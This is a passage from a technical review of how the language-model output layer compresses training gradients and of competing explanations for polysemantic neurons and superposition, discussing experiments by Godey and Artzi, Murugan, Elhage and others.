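The limit matters because the errors usually span many directions, which Godey and Artzi prove. If a context only ever precedes one token in the training data, its error is negative for that token and positive for every other. When the errors of many such contexts, each followed by a different token, are stacked as rows, each row has its negative entry in a different column. That entry is equal in magnitude to the sum of the row's positive entries. This makes the rows linearly independent, unless the next tokens cover the whole vocabulary, in which case the rank is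 $V-1$. Long contexts are nearly always unique in real text, so almost every token follows some context of this kind.

Some of these directions are much stronger than others. In the researchers' tests on Pythia-1B, with batches of up to 500,000 tokens, reconstructing 99.9% of the gradient at the logits took as many as 30,000 directions, but fewer than 1,000 were enough for 70%. Pythia-1B's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, so its head is wide enough that it could pass back more than half of the gradient's length if it were aligned with the strongest directions.

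Trained heads behave like random projections of the same rank, according to Godey and Artzi, and are not aligned in this way. A random projection from $V$ dimensions to $D$ keeps, on average, a fraction $D/V$ of a vector's squared length. For $D = 4{,}096$ and $V = 49{,}152$, that is 8.3% of the squared length, or about 29% of the length. A head also has to turn hidden states into predictions, so training can't choose its directions to suit the gradient alone.

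The surviving gradient also distinguishes poorly between related tokens. One test used GPT-2 models and the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When the correct token was "May", the gradient also favoured other months, along with "Might" and "Must". When the correct token was "1907", the gradient favoured nearby years and some unrelated word fragments.

### The limit on changes to the logits

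A training step changes both the hidden states and the head. Let $H$ hold the hidden states, with one row per context, so that the logits are $HW^\top$. If a step adds $\Delta H$ and $\Delta W$, the logits change by

$$\Delta H\, W^\top + (H + \Delta H)\,\Delta W^\top.$$

Each term is a product with inner dimension $D$, so each has rank at most $D$ and the total change has rank at most $2D$. If one could adjust every logit freely, the ideal change would follow the error, whose rank is close to $V$. The difference between the actual and ideal changes is at least as large as the part of the error beyond its $2D$ strongest directions.

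One experiment measured the effect of this compression by changing the logits of trained models by a fixed amount in two directions and comparing the loss. The first direction was the error itself, and the second was the change that a gradient step on the hidden states would produce. The second was orders of magnitude less efficient at reducing the loss, though the gap narrowed as $D$ grew. Two Pythia models with the same $D$ but different sizes, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, gave the same curve.

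The comparison uses a standard that no useful language model could meet. Adjusting every logit freely amounts to setting a separate answer for each context, so nothing learned from one context would carry over to another. A model generalises because it shares weights across contexts, but this sharing also prevents it from correcting each error independently. The experiment confirms that $D$ restricts the step, but it doesn't measure how much useful learning the restriction prevents.

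### Training with narrower heads

In their main experiment, Godey and Artzi tested whether gradient compression slows training. They trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of educational web text. The models all had the same six-layer network, with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and differed only in the head. Each head was a product of two matrices whose inner dimension, the head rank, was between 32 and 4,096. The model with rank 32 converged up to 16 times more slowly than the model with rank 4,096.

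The table gives results for five of the eight models after 11 billion tokens. The second column is the share of the gradient's length that a random projection of that rank would typically keep. Accuracy is the average over six multiple-choice benchmarks. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and lower perplexity is better.

| Head rank | Length kept by a random projection | Average accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
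|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.6% | 42.0% | 407 |
| 128 | 5.1% | 46.3% | 73 |
| 512 | 10.2% | 49.2% | 43 |
| 1,024 | 14.4% | 50.4% | 38 |
| 4,096 | 28.9% | 50.8% | 37 |

Most of the harm occurs at very low ranks. Going from rank 1,024 to 4,096 would double the gradient length that a random projection keeps, but it raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points. The model notes list rank 4,096 as having no bottleneck, although by this estimate the head would still remove about 96% of the gradient's length. The experiment only narrowed the path further than usual, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary model would gain from a wider one.

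The head's rank affects the predictions a model can make as well as the gradient, so the gradient may not explain every difference between the models. The notes attribute all the differences to it because the network below the head is the same. At rank 32, the log-probabilities have rank at most 33. This limit matters even if the model can get the most likely token right, because the training loss depends on the probability of whichever token comes next, likely or not.

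### Separating the forward and backward effects

Murugan tested the two effects separately. In one set of models, the head predicted and was updated as usual, but the gradient passed back through a low-rank approximation of $W$. Murugan rescaled this gradient to its normal size so that only its direction changed. In another set, the head itself had low rank, as in the original experiment. Murugan tuned the learning rate separately for each variant and ran each with five random seeds.

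The smaller network processed text as bytes and had a hidden state of 32 numbers. The larger one had a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a hidden state of 96 numbers and 2.26 million parameters. The table shows how much higher the validation loss was than with ordinary training.

| Full width | Rank kept | Backward path only | Low-rank head | First as share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 | 44% |
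| 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 | 44% |
| 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 | 69% |
| 96 | 48 | 0.0586 | 0.1795 | 33% |

The low-rank head was worse in every comparison, so the slowdown in the original experiment can't all be attributed to the gradient. But the backward restriction also clearly did harm, and in the smaller network its share of the harm grew at the most severe cut. That cut kept 1 in 8 directions, whereas a head rank of 32 out of 4,096 keeps 1 in 128. If the pattern continued at larger scale, which nobody has tested, the gradient could still explain much of the slowdown at the lowest ranks.

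Both experiments remove gradient directions that would normally pass back through the output layer. They therefore can't establish the stronger claim that a model would learn better if it received some of the directions that are normally lost.

Murugan's evidence also comes from very small models. The larger network has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the 2-billion-parameter models, and it trained on 1.23 million tokens instead of 11 billion. Its ordinary version finished with a loss of 5.97, a perplexity of about 390, so it had learned little about language. The 95% confidence interval for the backward penalty of 0.0586 runs from 0.017 to 0.101. Without the seed that Murugan also used for tuning, the interval runs from −0.005 to 0.111, which includes zero. The larger network also updated its low-rank backward matrix only every 20 steps. Murugan is the sole author and credits OpenAI's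 Codex, an AI coding system, with contributing to the experimental design, analysis and writing.

### What happens to the part that doesn't return

The part of the error that doesn't reach the hidden state still trains the head. By the outer-product rule, the head's gradient is $g h^\top$, which contains the whole error. In the four-token example, one step of size 1 changes the first two weights from 1 and 1 to 1.56 and 0.56, so the head can now give these two tokens different logits. The same error would now send the hidden state a gradient of −0.75 instead of −0.24.

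*Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret et al., 2026) proves a limit on how far one update can change the returned gradient. For a fixed error, the change is at most the largest distance between two tokens' weight updates, multiplied by the probability the model gave to wrong tokens. In the example, this limit is 0.56 and the actual change is 0.51. A direction lost at one step can therefore return at a later one, although this may take many small updates to the head.

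Murugan also trained models whose head updates lacked this part of the error. The loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89 over three seeds, far more than in any of the tests above. A rise is expected because, under plain gradient descent, removing this part confines every update to the space that the head's columns already span. In the example, the first two tokens would keep identical weights forever. So "destroyed" is too strong a word for what happens to this part of the error, at least for the model as a whole. The rest of the network might still learn faster if it received this part directly.

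Attempts to send the missing part of the gradient to the rest of the network have failed so far. Murugan tried fixed random return paths, paths that adapted to the strongest recent errors, and extra paths into several layers. None reliably beat ordinary backpropagation with a well-chosen learning rate. One learned path gave a small gain over a single step, but raising the learning rate by 10% gave a larger gain. Godey and Artzi had earlier tried three remedies, including a penalty that pushed the head's columns towards being perpendicular, and all three slowed training. They conclude that the problem needs a new kind of output layer. However, these failures would also occur if the missing part were of little use to the rest of the network.

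Murugan also tested whether the retained share of the gradient's length predicts learning, using 894 measurements from 37 experimental conditions. A baseline model predicted the final loss from basic facts such as the current loss and learning rate. Adding the retained share reduced the prediction error by 8.2%, but the uncertainty range, from a 23% improvement to a 3.4% worsening, is too wide to support either side.

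### Repeated symbols and unused tokens

The original paper also uses an artificial task called SpamLang. Each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times, and the model has to predict the next symbol. Models with a hidden state of 576 numbers learned this with small vocabularies but failed with large ones. Since a network of this size should easily represent the solution, the researchers attributed the failure to the gradient.

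Murugan points out that larger vocabularies also leave fewer examples of each symbol. With 131,072 symbols and 41 million training positions, each symbol appears about 300 times, but in blocks of 64, so there are only about five separate sequences for each symbol.

Murugan tested whether the repeats help by training a simple model to map each symbol to another in a fixed shuffled order. With four separate sequences per symbol, the loss was the same for sequences of length 1 and length 64. With 128 positions per symbol, the model reached 100% accuracy when trained on 128 sequences of length 1, but only 26.6% when trained on two sequences of length 64.

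This explanation for the failure is plausible but hasn't been fully tested. A shuffled mapping has to be memorised symbol by symbol, whereas a transformer could solve SpamLang by learning a general rule for copying. That rule would be easiest to learn when the input and output layers share their weights, yet the original experiments found little difference between shared and separate weights. Training the original transformer on more separate sequences per symbol would test the explanation more directly.

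In another experiment, Murugan kept the text the same but raised the byte-level model's number of output classes from 256 to 4,096 by adding classes that were never correct. The loss rose only slightly, from 2.259 to 2.264, which shows that a large output layer isn't harmful in itself. The experiment is a weak test of the gradient claim, though, because a model soon learns to give the unused classes almost no probability. Their errors then nearly vanish, and most of the signal still comes from the original 256 classes.

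### A second path for the gradient

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, October 2026) tested a model with a second path back from the loss. The model has a copying head alongside the usual one, which predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text. Because the copying head chooses among positions rather than the whole vocabulary, its gradient is compressed much less severely. It kept up to 85% of its gradient's length early in a sequence, while the ordinary head kept less than 1%.

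Adding the copying head improved training. In models with 135 million parameters and full attention, perplexity fell from 16.33 to 15.83, a difference far larger than the variation between seeds. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times faster. Predictions improved even where the model had almost no tendency to copy, which is consistent with the new gradient training the whole network better. The copying head may also have freed capacity for other things, since the network developed fewer attention heads of its own for copying.

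On SpamLang, the models with a copying head succeeded at every vocabulary size up to about 512,000, where the ordinary model reached 34% accuracy. This result is weak evidence about gradients, because every earlier position in a SpamLang sequence contains the correct answer. The copying head is therefore right wherever it points, and the model only has to learn to use it.

Two further experiments give more direct evidence about the cause, although each used a single seed. In the first, the researchers kept the copying head but blocked its gradient from reaching the rest of the network, and the improvement in loss shrank from 0.031 to 0.008. The gradient clearly contributes to the improvement, but blocking it could have this effect even without a bottleneck at the ordinary head, because any new component should work less well when the network below can't adapt to it.

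The second experiment used models trained on bytes, with a vocabulary of 257 entries and a hidden state of 576 numbers. Because the hidden state was larger than the vocabulary, the ordinary head lost none of the gradient, and the copying head brought no gain, as the bottleneck account predicts. However, the switch to bytes also shortened the context from 2,048 tokens to roughly 500, which left less text to copy from and could have removed some of the copying head's benefit.

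The results make it more likely that a wider path helps, but they don't meet the standard Murugan proposed, which is to show that training improves when a route for the missing signal is added without changing the predictions. The copying head changes the predictions as well as the gradient. The main text of the October paper doesn't mention Murugan's test, and no independent replication of either side's experiments appears to have come out by early October 2026.

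### What the limit means for hidden layers

A limit of $D$ directions does not further restrict the rank of the gradient in a layer with $D$ inputs and $D$ neurons, because the gradient is a $D$-by-$D$ matrix and its rank can never exceed $D$. The same is true of the wider MLP blocks. In the 2-billion-parameter models, these blocks expand 4,096 numbers to 16,384 and then shrink them back. The smaller dimension of both weight matrices is 4,096, so the rank of their gradients already cannot exceed that.

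The dispute is therefore about lost information. In the four-token example, two different mistakes produce the same gradient at the hidden state, so the network below can't respond to the difference between them. The network can still learn as many directions as it has dimensions, so any low rank in the gradients of its hidden layers would need a separate cause, such as the structure of their inputs.

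The models with narrow heads are an exception, because their gradients are limited to few directions near the output. With a head rank of 32, the error reaches the final hidden state in only 32 of its 4,096 directions. Neither paper's main experiments measured polysemantic neurons, but the eight models are public, and comparing their neurons could show whether passing the gradient through a narrower head increases polysemanticity. A difference could also have another cause, because a narrow head reduces the number of directions that the last layer needs for its predictions.

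## Why neurons come to represent several features

Low-rank gradients are one proposed reason why neurons respond to several unrelated features. Other proposed causes are limited capacity in the layer, how training allocates that capacity among features, chance at initialisation, and the large number of solutions in which features share neurons. None of these depends on the rank of the gradient, so a polysemantic neuron supports the low-rank explanation only if the other causes are unlikely in the same network.

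### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons by a shortage of dimensions. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and every feature changes at least one neuron, then at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without a shortage. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, perpendicular features along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ each changed both neurons, although the layer had enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

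If those two features are "dog" and "aeroplane", then before any non-linear function, half the sum of the two neurons' values is 1 for a dog and 0 for an aeroplane. Half the difference is 1 for an aeroplane and 0 for a dog. This recovers both features exactly, even when they occur together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this case as a 45-degree rotation of a layer with one feature per neuron. A rotation changes how the features line up with the neurons but not the angles between the features. The paper therefore defines superposition without reference to neurons. The feature directions must overlap, and some decoder must still be able to recover each feature to a given accuracy. Adding a third feature to the two-neuron layer makes some overlap unavoidable, so no rotation can give each feature its own neuron.

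Some tasks call for a rotation. The product of two numbers can be written as

$$xy = \tfrac14 (x+y)^2 - \tfrac14 (x-y)^2,$$

so two neurons that square their inputs can compute it exactly, one from $x+y$ and the other from $x-y$. Each responds to both $x$ and $y$, although there are only two quantities to represent. But if we call $x+y$ and $x-y$ the features, both neurons are monosemantic. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic partly depends on which properties the researcher chose to look for.

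### Too little room

A layer can store two features in one dimension if they rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, except when both are present and cancel out. For $p = 0.05$, this happens for one input in 400. The expected squared error, summed over both features, is $2p^2 = 0.005$. A layer that stores only the first feature and always outputs zero for the second has an error of $p = 0.05$, ten times as large.

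The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that a linear decoder explains at most half of the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the two features are.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the same trade-off with more features. Their model squeezes $n$ features into $m$ hidden dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

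Column $W_i$ of the weight matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the reconstruction error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2.$$

When only feature $i$ is present, with value 1, the errors come from two sources. Over all the features, they add up to

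$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2.$$

The first sum is small if the layer represents every feature well. The second measures interference, which occurs when one feature also changes the outputs for others. ReLU removes this interference when two features' directions have a negative inner product. A small negative bias also removes weak positive interference. Without ReLU, negative overlaps increase the loss as much as positive ones, and the best solution stores only the $m$ most important features.

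A model with two dimensions for five features stored more of them as they became rarer. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was present 20% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues describe these switches as phase changes, because a small change in sparsity or importance can produce a completely different arrangement. A short calculation for two features in one dimension shows where one switch occurs. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance $I \leq 1$, and let each be present with probability $p$. If the layer drops the second feature and always outputs its average, the expected loss is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If it stores the two features in opposite directions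 without a bias, the loss is $(1+I)p^2/6$. Sharing is better when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

For equally important features, this means being present less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important, the limit falls to 16%. In the better solution, the second direction has length zero on one side of the limit and length one on the other.

Elhage and colleagues found sharp boundaries both in their calculation and in trained models, but the calculation compared only a few candidate solutions. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath later found another solution in the version without a bias. When both features are common and important, they can end up pointing the same way, so the layer can't tell them apart.

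Because the hidden layer so far has no non-linear function, its activations can rotate freely without changing the output, and it makes little sense to ask what a single neuron represents. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained models with ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 models and kept the one with the lowest loss.

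When features were present at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. When features were present 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons still represented one feature each, while the other two shared three features. Below about 4%, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each of the ten features had its own pair, but every neuron was polysemantic.

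A neuron can also contribute to several computations. In another experiment, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers. Without sharing, each number needs two neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. All the neurons were monosemantic when the numbers were usually non-zero, and all were highly polysemantic when each number was non-zero only 0.1% of the time. At intermediate frequencies, the important features tended to have their own neurons and the less important ones shared neurons. Real networks often contain a similar mixture, but the resemblance is only suggestive because nobody knows the full list of features in a real network.

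### How training divides the dimensions

A lack of room explains why some features must share or disappear, but it leaves open which ones. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a problem of allocating a limited resource. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator includes $j = i$. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and one that the layer ignores has capacity 0. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

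In the pentagon, five directions of length one are spaced 72 degrees apart. Each has an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the two directions on the far side. The squares are 1, 0.095 and 0.655, so the capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655)} = \frac{1}{2.5} = 0.4.$$

Five features with a capacity of 0.4 each use up both dimensions exactly. In an opposite pair, each feature has a capacity of 0.5.

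Rotating all the directions together doesn't change their capacities. In the example with the dog and the aeroplane, both features have capacity 1 even though both neurons are polysemantic. Capacity therefore measures how much the directions overlap, but it can't detect neurons that are polysemantic only because of a rotation.

Scherlis and colleagues show that, at the lowest loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature with partial capacity. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if adding capacity to it keeps reducing the loss more than adding it elsewhere, right up to that limit. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss less than it would elsewhere.

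To calculate the shares, they used a model whose neurons square their inputs and whose task is to predict $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The answer depends on their kurtosis $k$, the average of $x_i^4$, which is high when a feature is usually zero but occasionally large. If $k$ is at most 3, its value for a normal distribution, each feature gets a full dimension or none. If $k$ is larger, features share dimensions when their importance lies in the range

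$$\frac{2}{k-1}\lambda < v_i < \lambda,$$

where the threshold $\lambda$ depends on how many dimensions are available. More important features get a dimension each and less important ones get nothing.

For a feature that is non-zero with probability $p$ and then uniformly distributed around zero, the kurtosis $k$ is $1.8/p$. Suppose two such features, with importances 1 and 0.5, share one dimension. If each is non-zero half the time, $k$ is 3.6 and, by the formula, the more important feature gets the whole dimension. If each is non-zero 10% of the time, $k$ is 18 and the features get capacities of 0.71 and 0.29. Sparsity makes sharing worthwhile here too, although the task and activation function differ from those used by Elhage and colleagues.

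The architecture also affects how many features one neuron represents. In the model by Elhage and colleagues, features often form small groups that don't interfere with one another, such as pairs or pentagons. With a suitable rotation, each neuron needs to respond to only a few features. In the quadratic model, all the partly represented features form one large group, and most neurons respond to many of them.

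### Chance at the start of training

Both of these explanations assume that dimensions are scarce. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues show how features can end up sharing a neuron even when there are more neurons than features.

Before training, random weights make some neurons respond slightly more than others to each feature. If training strengthens the largest response and removes the rest, the neuron that starts ahead ends up representing the feature. Two unrelated features share a neuron if the same one happens to start ahead for both. With $m$ neurons, any two features collide in this way with probability $1/m$. Among $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

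$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{2m}.$$

A collision lasts only if the two features have opposite signs on the shared neuron. The model reconstructs its features through a ReLU, like the earlier toy model, and the ReLU keeps the outputs of such features apart, so they can share the neuron without interference. Features with the same sign interfere, and at least one of them soon loses the neuron. About half of the collisions have opposite signs, which leaves roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. The table gives the expected numbers for 100 features.

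| Neurons | Collisions | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A neuron can still come to represent several features when a network has ten times as many neurons as features. This overlap mostly disappears only when the number of neurons is around the square of the number of features.

Only the strongest response to each feature remains because of an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the activations to the loss. Reducing the reconstruction error increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty decreases every weight by the same amount. If the increase is 0.1 times the weight and the decrease is 0.02, a weight of 0.3 grows because 0.03 exceeds 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 shrinks because its increase is only 0.01. The weight at which the two effects balance, 0.2 in this example, rises during training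 until only one weight per feature is left.

In experiments that kept the number of features fixed while increasing the number of neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons fell roughly as the formula predicts. The layer always had enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why some were polysemantic.

However, the set-up makes it unusually easy for features to share a neuron. Each training example contains exactly one feature, so two features on the same neuron never need to be represented together. One reader of the post predicted that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that this needs testing. They also note that few networks are trained with an L1 penalty on activations, and that other sources of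 sparse activations might have different effects.

One proposed remedy is to copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. If the neuron came to represent several features by accident, each copy might come to represent one of them, so the procedure could also serve as a test.

### More ways to overlap than to separate

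Training may also produce shared neurons because far more solutions use them than don't. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on a logical formula. The formula grouped the true-or-false inputs into eight pairs and was true if both inputs in at least one pair were true.

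Eight neurons would have been enough, because one neuron computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_{11} - 1)$ can detect one such pair. The trained network used groups of neurons instead. Six neurons had positive weights for both $x_3$ and $x_{11}$, four had positive weights for both $x_9$ and $x_{13}$, and two belonged to both groups. Another neuron responded to four pairs. The network could still distinguish the pairs because two inputs from the same pair activated more neurons in common than two inputs from different pairs did. Neurons with negative output weights helped cancel false positives.

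If no neuron may serve two pairs, each of the 16 neurons has nine options, one of the eight pairs or none, so there are at most $9^{16}$ arrangements, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. If each pair may instead use any four neurons, it has 1,820 options, and the eight pairs together have $1820^8$, or about $10^{26}$. All of these arrangements involve some sharing, because eight groups of four don't fit into 16 neurons without overlap. Adler and colleagues argue that gradient descent is more likely to reach the more common kind of solution and then stay there.

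They believe this but don't prove it. Many of the $10^{26}$ arrangements would not compute the formula, and the number of arrangements doesn't show how easily gradient descent reaches each kind. Sharing neurons also does little harm in this task, because the network's output never has to identify which pair was true. The network has only one output, which tends to lower the rank of the first layer's gradient, so the experiment doesn't rule out the gradient account.

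But the experiment shows that features can come to share neurons without an L1 penalty or an explicit push towards one neuron per feature. Each training example also contained between two and six true inputs, so parts of different pairs regularly occurred together. The experiment therefore avoids two of the main weaknesses of the initialisation experiments.

In larger tests, the formulas had 32 inputs and groups of four variables, and Adler and colleagues varied the number of groups. Errors began to appear when there were about as many groups as hidden neurons. About half of the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of the weights into those neurons were positive. With $j$ neurons and 32 inputs, this leaves about $8j$ positive weights. Each group uses four of them in every neuron that codes for it, so $g$ groups can have on average

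$$\frac{8j}{4g} = \frac{2j}{g}$$

coding neurons each. Errors started to accumulate when this number fell to about two. Too little room therefore explains why these networks eventually failed, but it can't explain why neurons were already shared when room was plentiful.

### Rank does not count features

In the toy model by Elhage and colleagues, the matrix $W^\top W$ turns the features into their reconstructions before the ReLU. It is $n \times n$, but its rank can't exceed the number of hidden dimensions $m$. The pentagon gives a five-by-five matrix with singular values 2.5, 2.5, 0, 0 and 0. Its rank and effective rank are both 2, although the layer represents five features.

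The five features are recoverable because of the ReLU and the bias. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the pre-activations are

$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31).$$

Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU leaves only the first entry nonzero, at about 0.69. Making the directions slightly longer and the bias proportionally more negative restores that entry to 1. The five features then produce five linearly independent outputs, even though their hidden activations all lie in one plane. However, the bias shrinks weak features too much and can erase them. Reconstruction also becomes less accurate when several features are present together.

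The width a layer needs depends mainly on how many features are present at the same time. Shi and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. If at most $k$ of $d$ features are present at once, a width of order $k\log(d/k)$ is enough to recover them exactly, given suitable feature directions and a decoder that searches for a sparse solution. With $k = 10$, increasing the number of possible features from 100,000 to a million raises this width by only 25%. Decoding with a single linear map requires a width that grows nearly with the square of $k$, but such a map can still read a very large number of rare features.

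Effective rank measures how many directions the activations use, which can be far fewer than the number of features. A high effective rank doesn't require many features either, since random noise in every direction also raises it.

Rank can still affect sharing because the total capacity of the features is at most the rank of $W$. A layer with 1,000 neurons but rank 20 has no more total capacity than a layer with 20 neurons. Low rank leads to superposition only when the layer represents more features than its rank. If this layer represents hundreds of features, their directions have to overlap, but 20 features could be perpendicular and each could have its own neuron.

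### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Calculating capacity requires knowing the feature directions. To estimate superposition in ordinary networks, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, 2025) first extract candidate features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large collection.

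They divide the total activation of each candidate feature by the total for all of them, which gives shares $p_i$ that add up to one. The effective number of features and the degree of superposition in a layer with $N$ neurons are then

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

$F$ has the same formula as effective rank but uses features in place of singular values. If the autoencoder found the five features of the pentagon and they were equally active, $F$ would be 5 and $\psi$ would be 2.5, while the effective rank would remain 2.

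In toy models, where the true features are known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a measure of superposition based on the weights. Bereska and colleagues then applied it to several other cases:

- Networks that performed simple algorithms had a $\psi$ of at most about 1, probably because their inputs were not sparse.
- In a network that first memorised its examples and later generalised suddenly, superposition dropped sharply at the moment of generalisation.
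- In Pythia-70M, a small language model, superposition peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced superposition. Marshall and Kirchner argued in 2024, however, that such noise makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network has to store each feature redundantly in several neurons. Both can be true because, when each feature takes up more neurons, fewer features fit in the layer and those that remain overlap on more neurons. A fall in superposition is therefore not good evidence that neurons have become easier to interpret.

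Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors, had mixed effects on superposition. Elhage and colleagues had found that superposition made toy models more than three times as vulnerable to such inputs, which suggests that adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it did when the task was complex or the network was small, but that it could increase the number of features when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity.

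All these results depend on the autoencoder finding the right features. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), autoencoders can split one feature into several or merge several into one when features often occur together. Shi and colleagues also note that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. The measure is probably more reliable for comparing similar networks than for counting the features in one network.

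*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out a difficulty in counting polysemantic neurons: a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts because the inputs share a word. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money could be detecting only the word.

### What each account predicts

The table shows how the four explanations differ in what they predict when a layer becomes wider, its features become rarer or training penalises large activations. The predictions about penalties in the second and fourth rows, and about rarer features in the fourth, are inferences from the theory.

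| Explanation | Wider layer | Rarer features | L1 penalty on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little room | More features at first, less sharing once most of them fit | More sharing | Less superposition, because weaker features disappear |
| Allocation of capacity | Important features gain their own dimensions and less important ones begin to share | A wider range of features shares | Features worth less than the penalty disappear |
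| Chance at the start | Sharing falls in proportion to width | Accidental sharing is more likely to last | Causes sharing by concentrating each feature in one neuron |
| Number of solutions | Sharing continues | Overlap does less harm, so more shared solutions work | Less sharing if the penalty favours small groups of neurons |

Experiments on width support more than one explanation. In a toy model with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the model represented. Because the number of features per dimension stayed the same, moderate widening would not have reduced superposition. Lecomte and colleagues found fewer collisions between features in wider layers, but those layers already had room for every feature.

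Adler and colleagues' results suggest that sharing can persist with even more room. With 64 neurons and only four groups of variables, each group had positive weights in about 14 of the roughly 32 neurons with positive output weights. Without sharing, the four groups would have needed about 56 such neurons, so some neurons must have had positive weights for more than one group. However, this counts only the signs of the weights, and some of the overlaps may have been too weak to matter.

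The L1 penalty has opposite effects in two of the toy models. In the model by Elhage and colleagues, adding the penalty can remove superposition but raises the loss. In the model by Lecomte and colleagues, the penalty makes features compete for single neurons. The results are compatible because the first model has too few dimensions for its features and the second has more than enough. An experiment on regularisation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the layer has enough dimensions for its features. The same caution applies to weight decay, which penalises the weights instead of the activations.

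Which features share a neuron may also indicate why they share it. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to take opposite directions, while features that often occur together tend to be perpendicular. If features share neurons because there are too few neurons for each to have its own, the features in a polysemantic neuron should rarely appear in the same input. Collisions at initialisation instead pair features at random, although pairs that often occur together may be less likely to survive training.

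## The argument that low-rank gradients force neurons to share features

Unlike the four explanations above, the one that Chaudhuri and colleagues propose depends on the rank of the gradient. Their argument concerns fusion networks, which combine several kinds of input, or modalities. Each of the $m$ modalities has an encoder $f_i$, a network that turns that input into a vector. Another network $\varphi$, the fusion head, takes all the vectors together, and a classifier $g$ turns its output into a prediction:

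$$\hat{y} = g\big(\varphi(f_1(x_1), f_2(x_2), \dots, f_m(x_m))\big).$$

For a hospital patient, $x_1$ might be the doctors' notes and $x_2$ the laboratory results. The encoders process these separately, so the fusion head is the first place where a neuron can respond to both.

The argument has five premises:

1. Gradient rank (Lemma 2 in the paper): as training continues, the rank of a layer's gradient updates converges to a value proportional to the rank of its average gradient outer product, or AGOP.
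2. Depth-rank duality (from an earlier paper): among features that predict the label equally well, deeper networks tend to keep those that take up fewer dimensions.
3. Polysemantic bottleneck (Theorem 2): the limited rank therefore draws the weights towards polysemantic neurons.
4. Collision (Lemma 1): the more modalities there are, the more often polysemantic neurons mix features from different ones.
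5. Interference (Theorem 1): noise from one modality shares neurons with useful features from another. The noise cancels the useful features of its own modality, and the network ends up ignoring that modality.

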